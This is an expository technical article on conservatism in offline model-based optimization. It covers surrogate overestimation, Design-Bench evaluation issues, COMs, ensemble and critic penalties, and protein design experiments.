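# Conservatism against improvement when optimizing designs on a learned model

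## Designing from a fixed set of past measurements

Offline model-based optimization is the search for high-scoring designs using only a fixed dataset of past designs and their scores. A design can be anything described by a list of numbers or letters, such as a DNA sequence, the chemical formula of a superconductor or the limb lengths of a robot. The usual method is to fit a model to the dataset and then search for a design with a higher predicted score than any on record. Engineers and scientists use this method when new tests are expensive, as with proteins, or dangerous, as with aircraft (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021, *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*).

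A learned model is most reliable near its training data, but better designs usually lie farther away. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, treat this as the basic dilemma of protein design with machine learning: an engineer who trusts the model too far from the data will probably "design rubbish", but will find nothing new without extrapolating. Many methods therefore include some conservatism, or pessimism, which means deliberately lowering the estimated value of designs that the data support poorly. Limiting how far the search can move from the data serves the same purpose. It is hard to decide how much restraint to apply when no new designs can be tested.

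### A DNA example

Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help to turn genes up or down. In 2016 Barrera and colleagues published measurements of how strongly a variety of human transcription factors bind to every possible DNA sequence eight letters long. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 such sequences. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, made a design problem out of the measurements for one factor and named it TF Bind 8. The algorithm receives the weaker-binding half of the sequences with their scores, and it has to propose sequences that bind strongly. (Their paper gives the total as 65,792, which is more than eight letters allow; Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, use the correct count.)

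Each sequence is a design, x. Its true binding strength, f(x), is the objective, also called the ground truth. The dataset D consists of N pairs (x_i, y_i), each a design and its measured score. The task is to find the x that maximizes f(x) using only D.

The algorithm cannot query f, so it uses a surrogate, f̂(x), which it can query freely. The surrogate is typically a neural network whose parameters minimize the average squared error on the dataset, (1/N) Σ (f̂(x_i) − y_i)². The oracle is the benchmark's ground truth, used to score the final designs. For TF Bind 8, it is a lookup table of all the measurements. An algorithm may query the surrogate millions of times but may not query the oracle before submitting its designs. Outside a benchmark, there is no oracle, and designs have to be tested in the laboratory.

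A design is out-of-distribution when it lies where the dataset has few or no examples, so the surrogate's prediction there has little or no support. How easily a search reaches such designs depends on the problem. In TF Bind 8, the dataset contains half of all eight-letter sequences, and a sequence outside it usually has neighbors in the dataset that differ by one letter. Another Design-Bench task has about 25,000 records of robot bodies, each with 60 adjustable dimensions, and almost every point in a space that large is far from every record.

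With the surrogate in hand, the simplest search is gradient ascent. It starts from a known design x_0, often one of the best in the dataset, and repeats the update

x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f̂(x_t)

for T steps. The gradient ∇f̂(x_t) is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The final point x_T is the proposal. DNA letters have no gradient, so for such tasks Design-Bench's version works on log-probabilities: each position in the sequence becomes four numbers, one for each letter, and the search adjusts these 32 numbers instead.

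The same loop is much safer when new measurements are possible. In online optimization, also known as active learning, the algorithm proposes a design, someone measures it, and the surrogate learns from the result. The search can be optimistic and try designs where the surrogate is uncertain, because the next measurement will correct a bad guess. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the offline problem as a "zero-round" version of active learning. With no new measurements, a bad guess stays in the surrogate and the search keeps relying on it.

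### Why the search finds overestimates

The surrogate equals the true objective plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x). Its gradient is ∇f(x) + ∇e(x), so each step of the ascent follows the gradient of the error as well as that of the objective. The regression keeps e small near the data, but elsewhere e is unconstrained and may be large in either direction. The search moves toward regions where e is large and positive. It avoids regions where e is large and negative, so those errors do little harm beyond hiding some good designs.

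Decision analysts described the problem long before neural networks were involved. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with a normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The person who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With a hundred such options, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.

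*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents search for better wing designs, gives the general form of the result for a search that screens many candidates and keeps the one with the highest surrogate score. If the surrogate's errors average zero given the true scores, the winner's surrogate score is, on average, at least as high as its true score. This is because the winner's surrogate score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate. The best candidate's surrogate score is right on average, and its true score is at least as high as the winner's. The gap grows with the number of candidates and with the variance of the errors, and in WingBench that variance is largest away from the data, where optimization pushes the search.

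Overestimating a design's value does not by itself lead to a worse choice. In the example with three worthless options, the chooser was wrong about the value, but no other choice would have been better. The damage comes when errors are larger for some designs than for others. Suppose that one design close to the data is worth 1 and the surrogate predicts this exactly, while a hundred designs far away are worth 0 and their estimates have errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate among the distant designs will be about 2.5, so the search will usually prefer that design to the nearby one. This is the case that matters for offline optimization, and conservatism tries to repair it. The argument above assumed errors that average zero, but a conservative method tries to make them negative wherever the data are thin, so that the search chooses a distant design only if it looks very good.

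Mistakes do even more harm in high-dimensional problems, because most possible designs are bad. Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs at random for some of the Design-Bench tasks, and these generally scored below the best in the dataset. Working designs occupy a small region of the space. A surrogate fitted mostly to them has little evidence about designs that fail, and nothing keeps gradient ascent within that region. The resulting proposals are often poor and sometimes invalid. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking, after reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

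### Why a better design can still exist

If the surrogate cannot be trusted away from the data, it may seem safest to hand back the best design on record. The case for trying to do better rests on structure in the objective. Design-Bench's illustration is an objective that is a sum over independent parts of the design:

f(x) = f_1(x[1]) + f_2(x[2]) + … + f_N(x[N]),

where x[1], x[2] and so on are separate groups of design variables. The dataset may contain the best setting of every part without containing any design that has all of them together. An algorithm that has learned the sum can put the best parts into one design, and that design will beat everything it has seen.

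Their toy problem has two variables and the objective f(x, y) = −x² − y², which has its maximum of 0 at the origin. Suppose the records include (0, 3), which scores −9, and (2, 0), which scores −4, but not (0, 0). Combining the x of the first point with the y of the second gives (0, 0), the optimum. A rule that forbade any departure from the data would exclude this point, even though both of its coordinates appear in the records.

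This works only to the extent that the objective has such structure and the surrogate has learned it. There is some reason to expect this structure in practice, since protein fluorescence, for example, partly decomposes into contributions from neighboring amino acids. In one of the benchmark's robot tasks, however, a small change in the angle of one leg can ruin the score even if everything else stays the same. The effects of parts that interact in this way do not simply add up, and a surrogate that treats them as additive will overestimate the combination. Designers can seldom tell from the data alone which situation they are in. Fannjiang and Listgarten add that the difficulty grows with the novelty sought, so a protein with a melting point one degree higher is a much safer target than one that catalyzes a reaction no known protein can.

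### How Design-Bench scores a method

Much of the evidence on how far a search should go comes from Design-Bench, a set of eight tasks whose set-up considerably affects which methods appear to work well. In the table, the best visible score is the score of the best design that the algorithm receives, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best design in the full dataset.

| Task | What the algorithm designs | Full dataset | Visible part | Best visible score | Oracle |
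|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence, 8 letters | 65,536 | lower half | 0.439 | lookup table |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence, 10 letters | 1,048,576 | 50,000 | 0.467 | lookup table |
| NAS | image-classifying network, 64 choices | 2,440 | lowest 70% | 0.436 | training the network |
| ChEMBL | molecule, 31 tokens | 1,093 | lower half | 0.605 | learned model |
| Superconductor | chemical formula, 86 amounts | 21,263 | lowest 80% | 0.400 | learned model |
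| Ant | body of a four-legged robot, 60 dimensions | 25,009 | lowest 40% (see below) | 0.565 | simulator |
| D'Kitty | body of a four-legged robot, 56 dimensions | 25,009 | lowest 40% (see below) | 0.884 | simulator |
| Hopper | weights of a robot's controller, 5,126 | 3,200 | all | 1.0 | simulator |

For the two robot-body tasks, the paper describes removing the top 40% of designs, which would leave about 15,000. *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) lists training sets of 10,004 designs each, which is 40% of the full 25,009. Later work seems to have trained on the lowest 40%, a harder problem than the one the paper describes.

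Hiding the best designs makes improvement measurable, but it also guarantees that better designs exist. On TF Bind 8, returning the best visible sequence scores 0.439, although the lookup table contains much stronger binders. A laboratory has no such guarantee, and its records may already contain something close to the best achievable design. The benchmark may therefore favor methods that move away from the data somewhat more than real design work would.

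To put the tasks on one scale, Design-Bench normalizes each score as (y − y_min)/(y_max − y_min), taking the minimum and maximum from the full hidden dataset, not just the visible part. A score above 1 means the proposal beats every design in the full dataset, and a score below 0 means it is worse than all of them. On TF Bind 8, the full dataset contains every possible sequence, so no score can exceed 1. The same score can represent different amounts of improvement over the visible data, which an average over tasks hides. A score of 0.9 is about double the best visible score on TF Bind 8 but barely above the best visible score of 0.884 on D'Kitty.

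In the Design-Bench protocol, each method submits 128 candidates. Trabucco and colleagues explain that picking one optimal design from offline data alone is very difficult, so they follow earlier work and score a batch. The main measure is the 100th percentile, the oracle's score for the best of the 128, averaged over eight runs. This rewards risk-taking. If each candidate had an independent 2% chance of being excellent and were otherwise useless, the batch would contain at least one excellent design about 92% of the time, and the failures would not lower the score. The measure is sensible for a laboratory that can make and test 128 sequences at once, but it is a poor guide for someone who will build one aircraft.

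The appendix also reports the 50th percentile, the score of the median candidate, which favors batches that are good throughout. The gamble just described would fail on this measure, while a method that stays near good known designs does comparatively well. The same method can therefore look too conservative at the 100th percentile and reliable at the 50th, so a claim that more or less conservatism helps is hard to interpret without knowing the percentile. Some papers add a percentile in between, such as the 80th in *ROOT* (2025). The 100th remains the main reported result, as in the main comparison of 25 methods in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026).

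The choice of oracle matters at least as much. With a lookup table, the score of a proposed sequence is a real measurement. The two robot-body tasks use the same physics simulator that produced the training scores, so the oracle is exact for the benchmark, though it may be wrong about a physical robot. For ChEMBL and Superconductor, new designs have no recorded scores and no one will synthesize them, so the oracle is a learned model, a random forest trained on the full dataset. Its training data include better designs than the algorithm is given, which is an advantage. But it also has to extrapolate when a method proposes a design unlike any in the dataset, and it may share errors with the surrogate because their training data overlap. If both models overestimate the same design, the benchmark would count it as a success.

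The severity of this problem varies. The Design-Bench paper reports a rank correlation between the oracle and held-out measurements of about 0.92 for Superconductor and 0.71 for ChEMBL. *ExPT* (2023) plots the Superconductor oracle's predictions against the dataset's scores, finds only a weak correlation, and leaves the task out of its experiments for that reason. The two Superconductor findings are hard to reconcile. Both also concern designs in the dataset, so neither tests the oracle on the kind of new formula that a search would propose.

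Surana and colleagues tested how a ranking of design methods changes when only the oracle changes. They used two tasks with learned oracles that Design-Bench had considered and dropped, one on a fluorescent protein and the other on a stretch of DNA that affects how much protein a cell makes. They retrained the same oracle with five random seeds and ranked twelve design methods under each. On the protein task, three different methods came first, depending on the seed. When they changed the oracle's architecture, one method that came second under one model came last under the other two. They suspect that the oracles generalize poorly to sequences outside their training data, and they argue that a method which leads consistently on the DNA task does so by exploiting this weakness. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still uses both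 tasks, with 128 candidates and a learned oracle.

Later studies usually drop three of the eight tasks: Hopper, ChEMBL and NAS. The scores in the Hopper dataset disagree with the task's own simulator, which *ROMO* (2023) traces to a mix-up between normalized and unnormalized inputs. The simulator's scores are also noisy, as shown by repeated runs in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023). *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) leaves out ChEMBL because almost all methods produce the same result on it, and NAS because training a new network for every candidate takes a lot of compute. The remaining tasks are TF Bind 8, TF Bind 10, Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty. Superconductor is the only one of the five with a learned oracle, so its results deserve less weight where they disagree with the other four.

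## How moving away from the data first helps and then hurts

The early steps of a gradient search usually improve the true score, and the later ones undo the improvement.

Let x_0 be the starting design and x the design on which the search ends. The true value is the prediction minus the surrogate's error, f(x) = f̂(x) − e(x). Writing this for both designs and subtracting gives

f(x) − f(x_0) = [f̂(x) − f̂(x_0)] − [e(x) − e(x_0)].

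The true gain equals the predicted gain minus the growth in the overestimate. The search can compute the predicted gain and increases it at every step, but measuring the growth in the overestimate requires testing designs. Only this growth matters, so overestimating every design by the same amount does no harm.

Near the data, a good surrogate gets both the value and the slope of the objective roughly right. The predicted value then rises faster than the overestimate, so the true value rises too. Farther out, the overestimate grows at an increasing rate, and the true value peaks where the overestimate starts to rise as fast as the prediction. Beyond that point, each step raises the predicted value and lowers the true one. This pattern is typical but not guaranteed. If the surrogate has the wrong slope at x_0, the true value can fall from the first step.

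Trabucco and colleagues saw scores rise and then fall when they ran plain gradient ascent and scored the designs with the oracle after every step, using the number of steps as a proxy for distance from the data. The designs scored well at a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse with further steps.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the true objective is f(x) = x − x²/2 and all the records lie close to x = 0. The squared term is tiny there (0.005 at x = 0.1), so a regression could easily return the straight line f̂(x) = x, which overestimates the objective by e(x) = x²/2. For a search that starts at 0, a move to x has a predicted gain of x and a true gain of x − x²/2. The true value peaks at x = 1, returns to zero at x = 2 and keeps falling after that.

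A straight line has no maximum, so an unrestrained search would go on forever. One way to limit it is to maximize x − λx²/2 instead, where λ is the penalty strength. The slope of this expression, 1 − λx, is zero at x = 1/λ, so the search stops there. The true value of the chosen design is then 1/λ − 1/(2λ²).

| Penalty strength λ | Chosen design x | Predicted value f̂(x) | Overestimate e(x) | True value f(x) |
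|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The best setting is λ = 1 because the penalty then equals the surrogate's error at every x, so the search in effect maximizes the true objective. The predicted value improves with every row, so choosing λ by the predicted value would select the worst row. The records near 0 would not help choose λ either, because other objectives fit them just as well.

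Setting λ too low does more harm than setting it too high. Doubling λ from its best value loses 0.125, while halving it loses 0.5 and quartering it loses 4.5. Setting λ too high can never lose more than 0.5, the whole available improvement, because at worst the search stays at the starting design. The loss from setting it too low has no limit in this example. Real scores usually have a minimum, but that may be the score of a protein that does nothing at all.

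### Distance, error and conservatism

Distance from the data, surrogate error and conservatism are separate, and much of the disagreement about how far to search comes from confusing them. They are easy to confuse in this example because distance determines the size of the error and also affects the penalty.

Distance is how far a design lies from the records. It depends on the measure chosen, such as the number of changed letters or the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, but not on the surrogate.

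A surrogate's error can be large for a design one letter away from a design in the data and small for one much farther away. Error also matters much more in some parts of the design space than in others. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* proves that, when a standard gradient method is used to minimize a convex (bowl-shaped) function, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path the method takes.

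A designer can deliberately make a method conservative by subtracting a penalty p(x) from the surrogate. The search then climbs f̂ − p, whose error is e − p, where e is the surrogate's own error. The estimate is still too high where p is smaller than e and too low where p is larger. Both errors can mislead the search, in different ways.

*ROMO* gives an example using a standard three-variable test function with several peaks. The experiment fixed one variable and started the search from some of the worst designs in the dataset, whose true values averaged 0.12. Plain gradient ascent reached an average of 1.00. Conservative objective models (COMs), which train the surrogate to predict low values for the designs that gradient ascent finds, reached 1.13. ROMO's method, which bases its predictions partly on similar records, reached 1.82. The COMs search often got stuck at points that were not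 peaks of the true function. The paper's guess is that the predictions were too low in some places, which created false peaks beside them.

COMs still did better than plain ascent on average, so its conservatism probably helped more than it hurt. The paper also argues that excess conservatism does little harm when the search starts from the best designs in the data, because the search only misses some better designs. A search that starts from poor designs has to pass through regions with little data to reach good ones, and excess conservatism can stop it from getting there.

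### A test with real proteins

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested designs at different distances from the training data in the laboratory. They worked with GB1, a protein fragment of 56 amino acids that binds to antibodies. Their training data covered nearly all variants of GB1 with one or two mutations (changed amino acids). They fitted eight models of several kinds and searched each for strong binders at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations from the natural protein. This gave 41 designs for each model and distance, or almost 2,000 in total. The team displayed the designs on the surface of yeast cells and measured how well they bound to antibodies.

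At five and ten mutations, nearly all the designs from the two simplest models bound more strongly than the natural protein, but the success rate fell sharply beyond that. The team also tested ten of the binding designs individually. All five with five to ten mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations bound more weakly. Far from the data, the models' predictions became so extreme that the team thought them unlikely to be valid. The tested distances are too widely spaced to locate the peak exactly, but for these models and this protein it lies below 20 mutations, several times farther out than the training data.

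An earlier study by partly the same group, *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (Gelman, Fahlberg and colleagues, 2021), found a similar limit. The researchers made five GB1 designs at increasing distances from the natural protein. The best one bound at least ten times as tightly as the natural protein, but the designs with more than ten mutations did not dissolve properly.

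The team measured full binding curves for several of the 2023 designs and found that their binding strength at equilibrium was not significantly different from that of the natural protein. The designs seemed to release the antibody more slowly, and the team suspects that the original training experiment had partly measured this slower release. If so, the models extrapolated well on the quantity in their data, but that quantity was not quite the one an engineer would have wanted.

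### Moving along the frontier and raising it

For a given dataset and surrogate, the frontier is the best true value that the search can reach at each distance from the data. In the one-dimensional example, it is the curve d − d²/2, where d is the distance. Changing λ only moves the search along this curve, but a better surrogate can raise the curve.

The best distance to move from the data depends on the surrogate as well as on the data. An example needs a second variable, because in one dimension there is only one design at each distance to the right of the data. Let the truth be f(x, z) = x − (x² + z²)/2, and suppose that z hardly varies in the records. One surrogate, f̂(x, z) = x + z, wrongly gives z a slope. A better one is f̂(x, z) = x. Starting from (0, 0), the search moves diagonally on the first surrogate, and the true value at distance d is d/√2 − d²/2, which peaks at 0.25 when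 d is about 0.7. On the second, the search moves straight along x, and the true value peaks at 0.5 when d is 1. No penalty strength would let the first surrogate reach that value.

In the GB1 experiment, Fahlberg and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors all along a protein. The networks were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein and diverged more and more beyond that. At ten mutations, few designs from single networks were strong binders. When the team instead searched on the median prediction of all 100 networks, the designs at that distance were about as good as those of the simplest models. Each network had its own random errors, like the false slope on z, and taking the median cancelled many of them.

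The team also searched on a more cautious combination, the 5th percentile of the 100 predictions, which did about equally well. The improvement therefore came mostly from combining the networks, and the extra caution seems to have added little. The cautious version did produce the most distant design that still worked, with 20 mutations, but that design bound much more weakly than the natural protein, and a single design is little evidence that caution helps.

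The frontier also depends on the objective. The single convolutional networks designed proteins with 50 mutations that still appeared on the yeast surface, which generally requires folding, but the proteins no longer bound to antibodies. Someone who needed only a folded protein could have moved much farther from the data with these models than someone who needed a binder.

If one method beats another at their default settings, it may have a higher frontier, or its default may be closer to its own peak. Telling which requires comparing the methods at equal distances from the data or at each method's best setting.

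### When the peak is somewhere else

The rise and fall assumes that the surrogate's error grows fairly smoothly with distance. Three kinds of problem depart from this.

*A cliff next to the data.* Suppose the true function is f(x) = x up to x = 0.2 and x − 3 beyond it, while the surrogate is still f̂(x) = x, which is exact up to the cliff. The previously ideal penalty strength, λ = 1, sends the search to x = 1, where the true value is −2. Stopping the search by x = 0.2 requires λ to be at least 5. With many variables, a distance penalty this strong also stops the search close to the data in directions that have no cliff.

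In Design-Bench's D'Kitty robot task, a slight change in the angle of one leg can make the score collapse. When Trabucco and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on this task from the 128 best records, the median final score was 0.509, while the best of those records scored 0.884. Such cliffs may be one reason for the low median, though the benchmark does not isolate the cause.

When the objective is a sum of independent parts and the records contain good settings for every part, a surrogate that has learned the sum never has to extrapolate within a part. Suppose that improving each part moves the design by one unit, raises its predicted value by g, and raises the overestimate by at most ε. Improving N parts then moves the design a distance of √N and raises its true value by at least N(g − ε). As long as g exceeds ε, the true value keeps rising until every part has its best setting, so staying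 closer to the data only gives a worse design.

Few real objectives split this cleanly. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* fitted models to measurements of fluorescent proteins and found that the summed effects of individual mutations explained between 59% and 82% of the variance on held-out data. The rest includes measurement noise and interactions between mutations. A protein with two mutations has one pair that can interact, but a protein with 10 has 45 pairs and one with 48 has 1,128, so a model that is nearly right about pairs can be badly wrong about large combinations. The same paper estimates that perhaps only one in a hundred billion of the possible sequences 48 mutations away from one of these proteins still works. An additive surrogate may be useful well beyond the data, as in the GB1 experiment, but only up to some distance.

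If the dataset already contains the best possible design, x_0, the true gain cannot be positive, and any predicted gain comes entirely from growth in the overestimate. The frontier falls from the start, so the best choice is to keep x_0.

Hopper is the only Design-Bench task that withholds no designs, so it comes closest to testing this. The best design in its dataset scores 1.0. For six of the ten methods that Trabucco and colleagues compared, the best of 128 proposals scored below 1.0, so returning the best design in the dataset would have beaten them. The other four scored higher, and COMs reached 2.06, so the dataset did not contain the optimum. Both comparisons are less reliable because Hopper's recorded scores disagree with its simulator.

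## How penalty strength limits the distance

In the one-dimensional example, the search subtracted a fixed function of distance, the penalty λx²/2, from a surrogate that was already trained. Conservative objective models (COMs) instead build the restraint into the surrogate's training, with a weight α that sets its strength. Raising α keeps the search closer to the data.

### The COMs loss

To train the surrogate, Trabucco and colleagues minimize

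α (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²],

where E_D is an average over the records and E_μ is an average over designs that a search would reach. To find those designs, the method runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, starting from records in the dataset, and keeps the end points.

The squared term is the ordinary regression loss. The E_μ term lowers the predictions at the end points, where overestimates are most likely. On its own, it would also lower the predictions for the records, because a neural network's outputs at similar designs tend to move together. The E_D[f̂(x)] term counteracts this by raising the predictions for the records. The surrogate changes with every update, so the method keeps finding new end points. The final search starts from the best record and takes the same 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

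The effect of α is easiest to see for an imaginary surrogate that can give every design its own value, independently of the others. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f̂(x) = y(x) − α (μ(x)/D(x) − 1),

where D(x) is the design's share of the records and μ(x) is its share of the end points. If a design makes up 1% of the records and 3% of the end points, an α of 0.5 lowers its predicted score by 1. A recorded design on which the search never ends gains 0.5. For an end point that is absent from the records, D(x) is zero and no measurement holds the prediction up, so the imaginary surrogate would lower it without limit. A real network cannot do this, because its output can change only so fast between one design and the next.

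### How α sets the distance

The one-dimensional example shows how α controls the distance. The true objective is f(x) = x − x²/2, there are two records, at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, and the surrogate is a straight line. Ordinary regression gives the line a slope of 1. The search takes 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.08, so it travels four times the slope. Minimizing the COMs loss with the end points held fixed at each update gives a slope of 1/(1 + 400α). The table shows the result for a search that starts from the better record, whose true value is 0.095. The gap is the average prediction at the end points minus the average prediction at the records, in standard deviations of the recorded scores.

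| α | Distance moved | Gap | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 | 4.095 | −4.305 |
| 0.0025 | 2 | 10 | 1.045 | −0.105 |
| 0.0075 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.270 | 0.495 |
| 0.0225 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| 0.0975 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

The best α here is about 0.0086. With a smaller α, the surrogate still overestimates distant designs and the search goes too far. With a much larger one, the surrogate is nearly flat and the search barely moves away from the recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues describe both failures.

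The penalty also makes the surrogate less accurate on the records. At α = 0.0075, the line predicts a difference of 0.05 between the two records, although the measured difference is 0.2. A straight line has only one slope, so lowering its distant predictions also flattens it among the records. A neural network can keep the right slope among the records and flatten out beyond them, so it should lose less accuracy on the records.

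### Replacing α with a threshold

It is difficult to choose one α for many tasks because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If every score in a dataset is ten times larger, the squared error grows a hundredfold but the penalty only tenfold, so α has to be ten times larger to have the same effect. Trabucco and colleagues therefore minimize the regression term alone, subject to the constraint

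E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ.

The left side is the gap from the table, and the user chooses its limit, τ. α becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily training penalizes violations of the constraint. Training adjusts α alongside the network, raising it when the gap exceeds τ and lowering it when the gap is smaller.

Before training, the method standardizes the recorded scores and the design variables by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. τ is therefore measured in standard deviations of the scores, whatever their original units. Trabucco and colleagues used τ = 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and τ = 2.0 for all tasks with discrete ones. With τ = 0.5, the model may predict scores for the designs that the search reaches that are, on average, half a standard deviation higher than its predictions for the recorded designs.

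Normalizing the scores would also make a fixed α independent of their scale, but τ has the further advantage of specifying the size of the gap directly. The number 400 in the example comes from the spread of the records and the length of the search, so another dataset would need a different α to produce the same gap. With a threshold, training finds that α automatically.

A τ shared across tasks can still be wrong for a particular one, because the standard deviation measures how much the recorded scores vary and is a poor guide to how far the surrogate can be trusted. In the example, τ = 0.5 moves the search by about 0.45 and gives a reasonable true value of about 0.40. If the objective has a cliff at x = 0.2, as in the earlier example, the records look almost the same and the search moves just as far, which takes it past the cliff. Stopping before the cliff would require a τ of 0.025, which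 is 20 times stricter.

### What the lower bound promises

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is sufficiently large, the surrogate's average prediction over the end points is no higher than their average true value:

E_μ[f̂(x)] ≤ E_μ[f(x)].

The proof assumes that the true objective is Lipschitz, meaning its value cannot change faster than some rate L per unit of distance. The surrogate must be Lipschitz too, with a rate L̂ sufficiently larger than L, because a surrogate that is correct at a record must be able to fall faster than the objective with distance from that record. Otherwise, the objective could drop below the surrogate before the penalty could bring the surrogate down.

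The proof also uses the neural tangent kernel, a description of very wide networks in which each small training step changes the predictions nearly linearly. The kernel measures how much training on one design changes the prediction for another. The proof compares training steps with and without the penalty. The argument, which follows a proof for an offline reinforcement learning method, is that the penalty lowers the average prediction at the end points. A larger α lowers it more. The proof also adds a little random noise to the search so that every design has some chance of being an end point.

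The result holds only on average, so the surrogate may overestimate some end points if it underestimates others enough. A search for the highest prediction will tend to pick the overestimated ones. The introduction to the COMs paper makes the stronger claim that the surrogate never overestimates unfamiliar designs close to the data. For the design that the final search returns, the bound holds only with an added offset, which depends on L̂ and on that design's distance from the other end points.

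The result also doesn't give a value for α. The practical method chooses α to satisfy the threshold, which may not make it large enough for the bound to hold. For example, if τ = 0.5 and the end points are truly one standard deviation worse than the average record, the threshold allows the surrogate to overestimate them by 1.5 standard deviations on average.

Even when the bound holds, the chosen design may be poor. In the last three rows of the table, the predicted value is below the true value, as the bound requires, but the true value falls from 0.495 to 0.180 as α increases. A surrogate that predicted a very low score for every unfamiliar design would satisfy the bound and never improve on the data. Theorems presented later, about the lower confidence bound (LCB), limit how much worse the chosen design can be than the best one.

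### An unexplained result for τ

Trabucco and colleagues tested several values of τ on two tasks, Hopper and UTR, the task on DNA and protein production that Design-Bench later dropped. They recorded the true score of the best design after every step of the search. They concluded that COMs are robust to the choice of τ and that, within the range they tried, a higher τ made the search more stable.

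The constraint implies the opposite of this claim. A higher τ allows a larger gap, so the surrogate should be less conservative and the search less stable. The claim appears in both the caption and the main text, so it is unlikely to be a slip. *ROMO* adopts the threshold and keeps it on the same side of the inequality, so a higher τ loosens the constraint there too.

There are at least two possible explanations. A strict constraint may have distorted the surrogate so much that loosening it helped, or τ may have entered the experiments with the opposite sign from the published formula. The paper does not settle this. Anyone who uses COMs can check the direction of τ's effect by training with two values and comparing the gaps, without testing any designs.

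The two tasks are also weak evidence for robustness. Hopper's recorded scores don't match those from its simulator. For UTR, Trabucco and colleagues replaced the recorded scores with the learned oracle's predictions, so the same model produced the training scores and evaluated the final designs.

### Penalizing disagreement between models

The LCB, f̂(x) − κb(x), subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the prediction. Often b(x) is the standard deviation of several surrogates' predictions, and κ, the uncertainty multiplier, has the same role as α. An engineer can change κ without retraining the surrogates, but changing α or τ requires training a new one.

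The strength of the penalty cannot make up for a poor measure of uncertainty. Suppose an engineer fits many straight lines through the origin to noisy records in the one-dimensional example, and their slopes average 1 with a standard deviation of s. At a distance x, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of sx, so the LCB with penalty strength κ is (1 − κs)x. The LCB rises forever if κ is below 1/s, so the search never stops, and it falls from the start if κ is above 1/s, so the search stays at zero. No κ stops the search near the best design at x = 1, because all the lines leave out the curve.

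Kim and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be less reliable in practice than those from Gaussian processes, statistical models that return an uncertainty with every prediction. The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data takes about eight times as much.

Another option is to train several surrogates and optimize the lowest of their predictions. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of two predictions is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Taking the minimum is therefore similar to using an LCB whose κ increases with the number of models.

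Trabucco and colleagues compared optimizing the minimum of several surrogates' predictions with optimizing their mean. Averaged over seven tasks, the best of 128 designs had a normalized score of 0.829 with the minimum, 0.852 with the mean, and 0.750 with a single surrogate. The median designs scored 0.529, 0.528 and 0.464, respectively. As in the GB1 protein experiment, combining models helped, but using the minimum instead of the mean made little difference.

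### A penalty that sets its own strength

In COMs the penalty is part of the surrogate. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) leave the surrogate unchanged and train a second network, the source critic, to give high scores to records and low scores to the search's proposals. They limit how fast the critic's score can change as the design changes. A design satisfies their constraint if its critic score is at least as high as the average record's.

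One of their tasks shows why such a penalty can help. The aim is to find molecules that dissolve in oil much more readily than in water, with few rings and a structure chemists can easily synthesize. Only 6.7% of the recorded molecules contain a ring. The surrogate's typical error was 4.6 across the dataset, but 16.5 for molecules with at least one ring and 25.5 for those with two or more. An unrestrained search proposed a molecule with two rings. With the critic, the search proposed a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, compared with 11.3 for the best recorded molecule.

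The search maximizes the surrogate's prediction plus λ times the margin by which a design satisfies the constraint. To choose λ, the method tries 200 weights w between 0 and 1, where λ = w/(1 − w). For each weight, it draws random designs, keeps the one where the combined score has the smallest gradient, and uses the score there as an estimate of the maximum. It discards the weight if that gradient is still too large. Of the remaining weights, it picks the one with the lowest estimated maximum.

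Choosing the λ with the lowest maximum follows from the theory of constrained optimization. If the search could gain by breaking the constraint, a larger λ would reduce that gain. If the search satisfies the constraint with room to spare, a smaller λ would give a lower maximum. At the right λ, neither change lowers the maximum. The algorithm does not find this λ exactly, because it samples designs at random and because it multiplies each maximum by 1 − w before comparing them, which can change the λ it picks.

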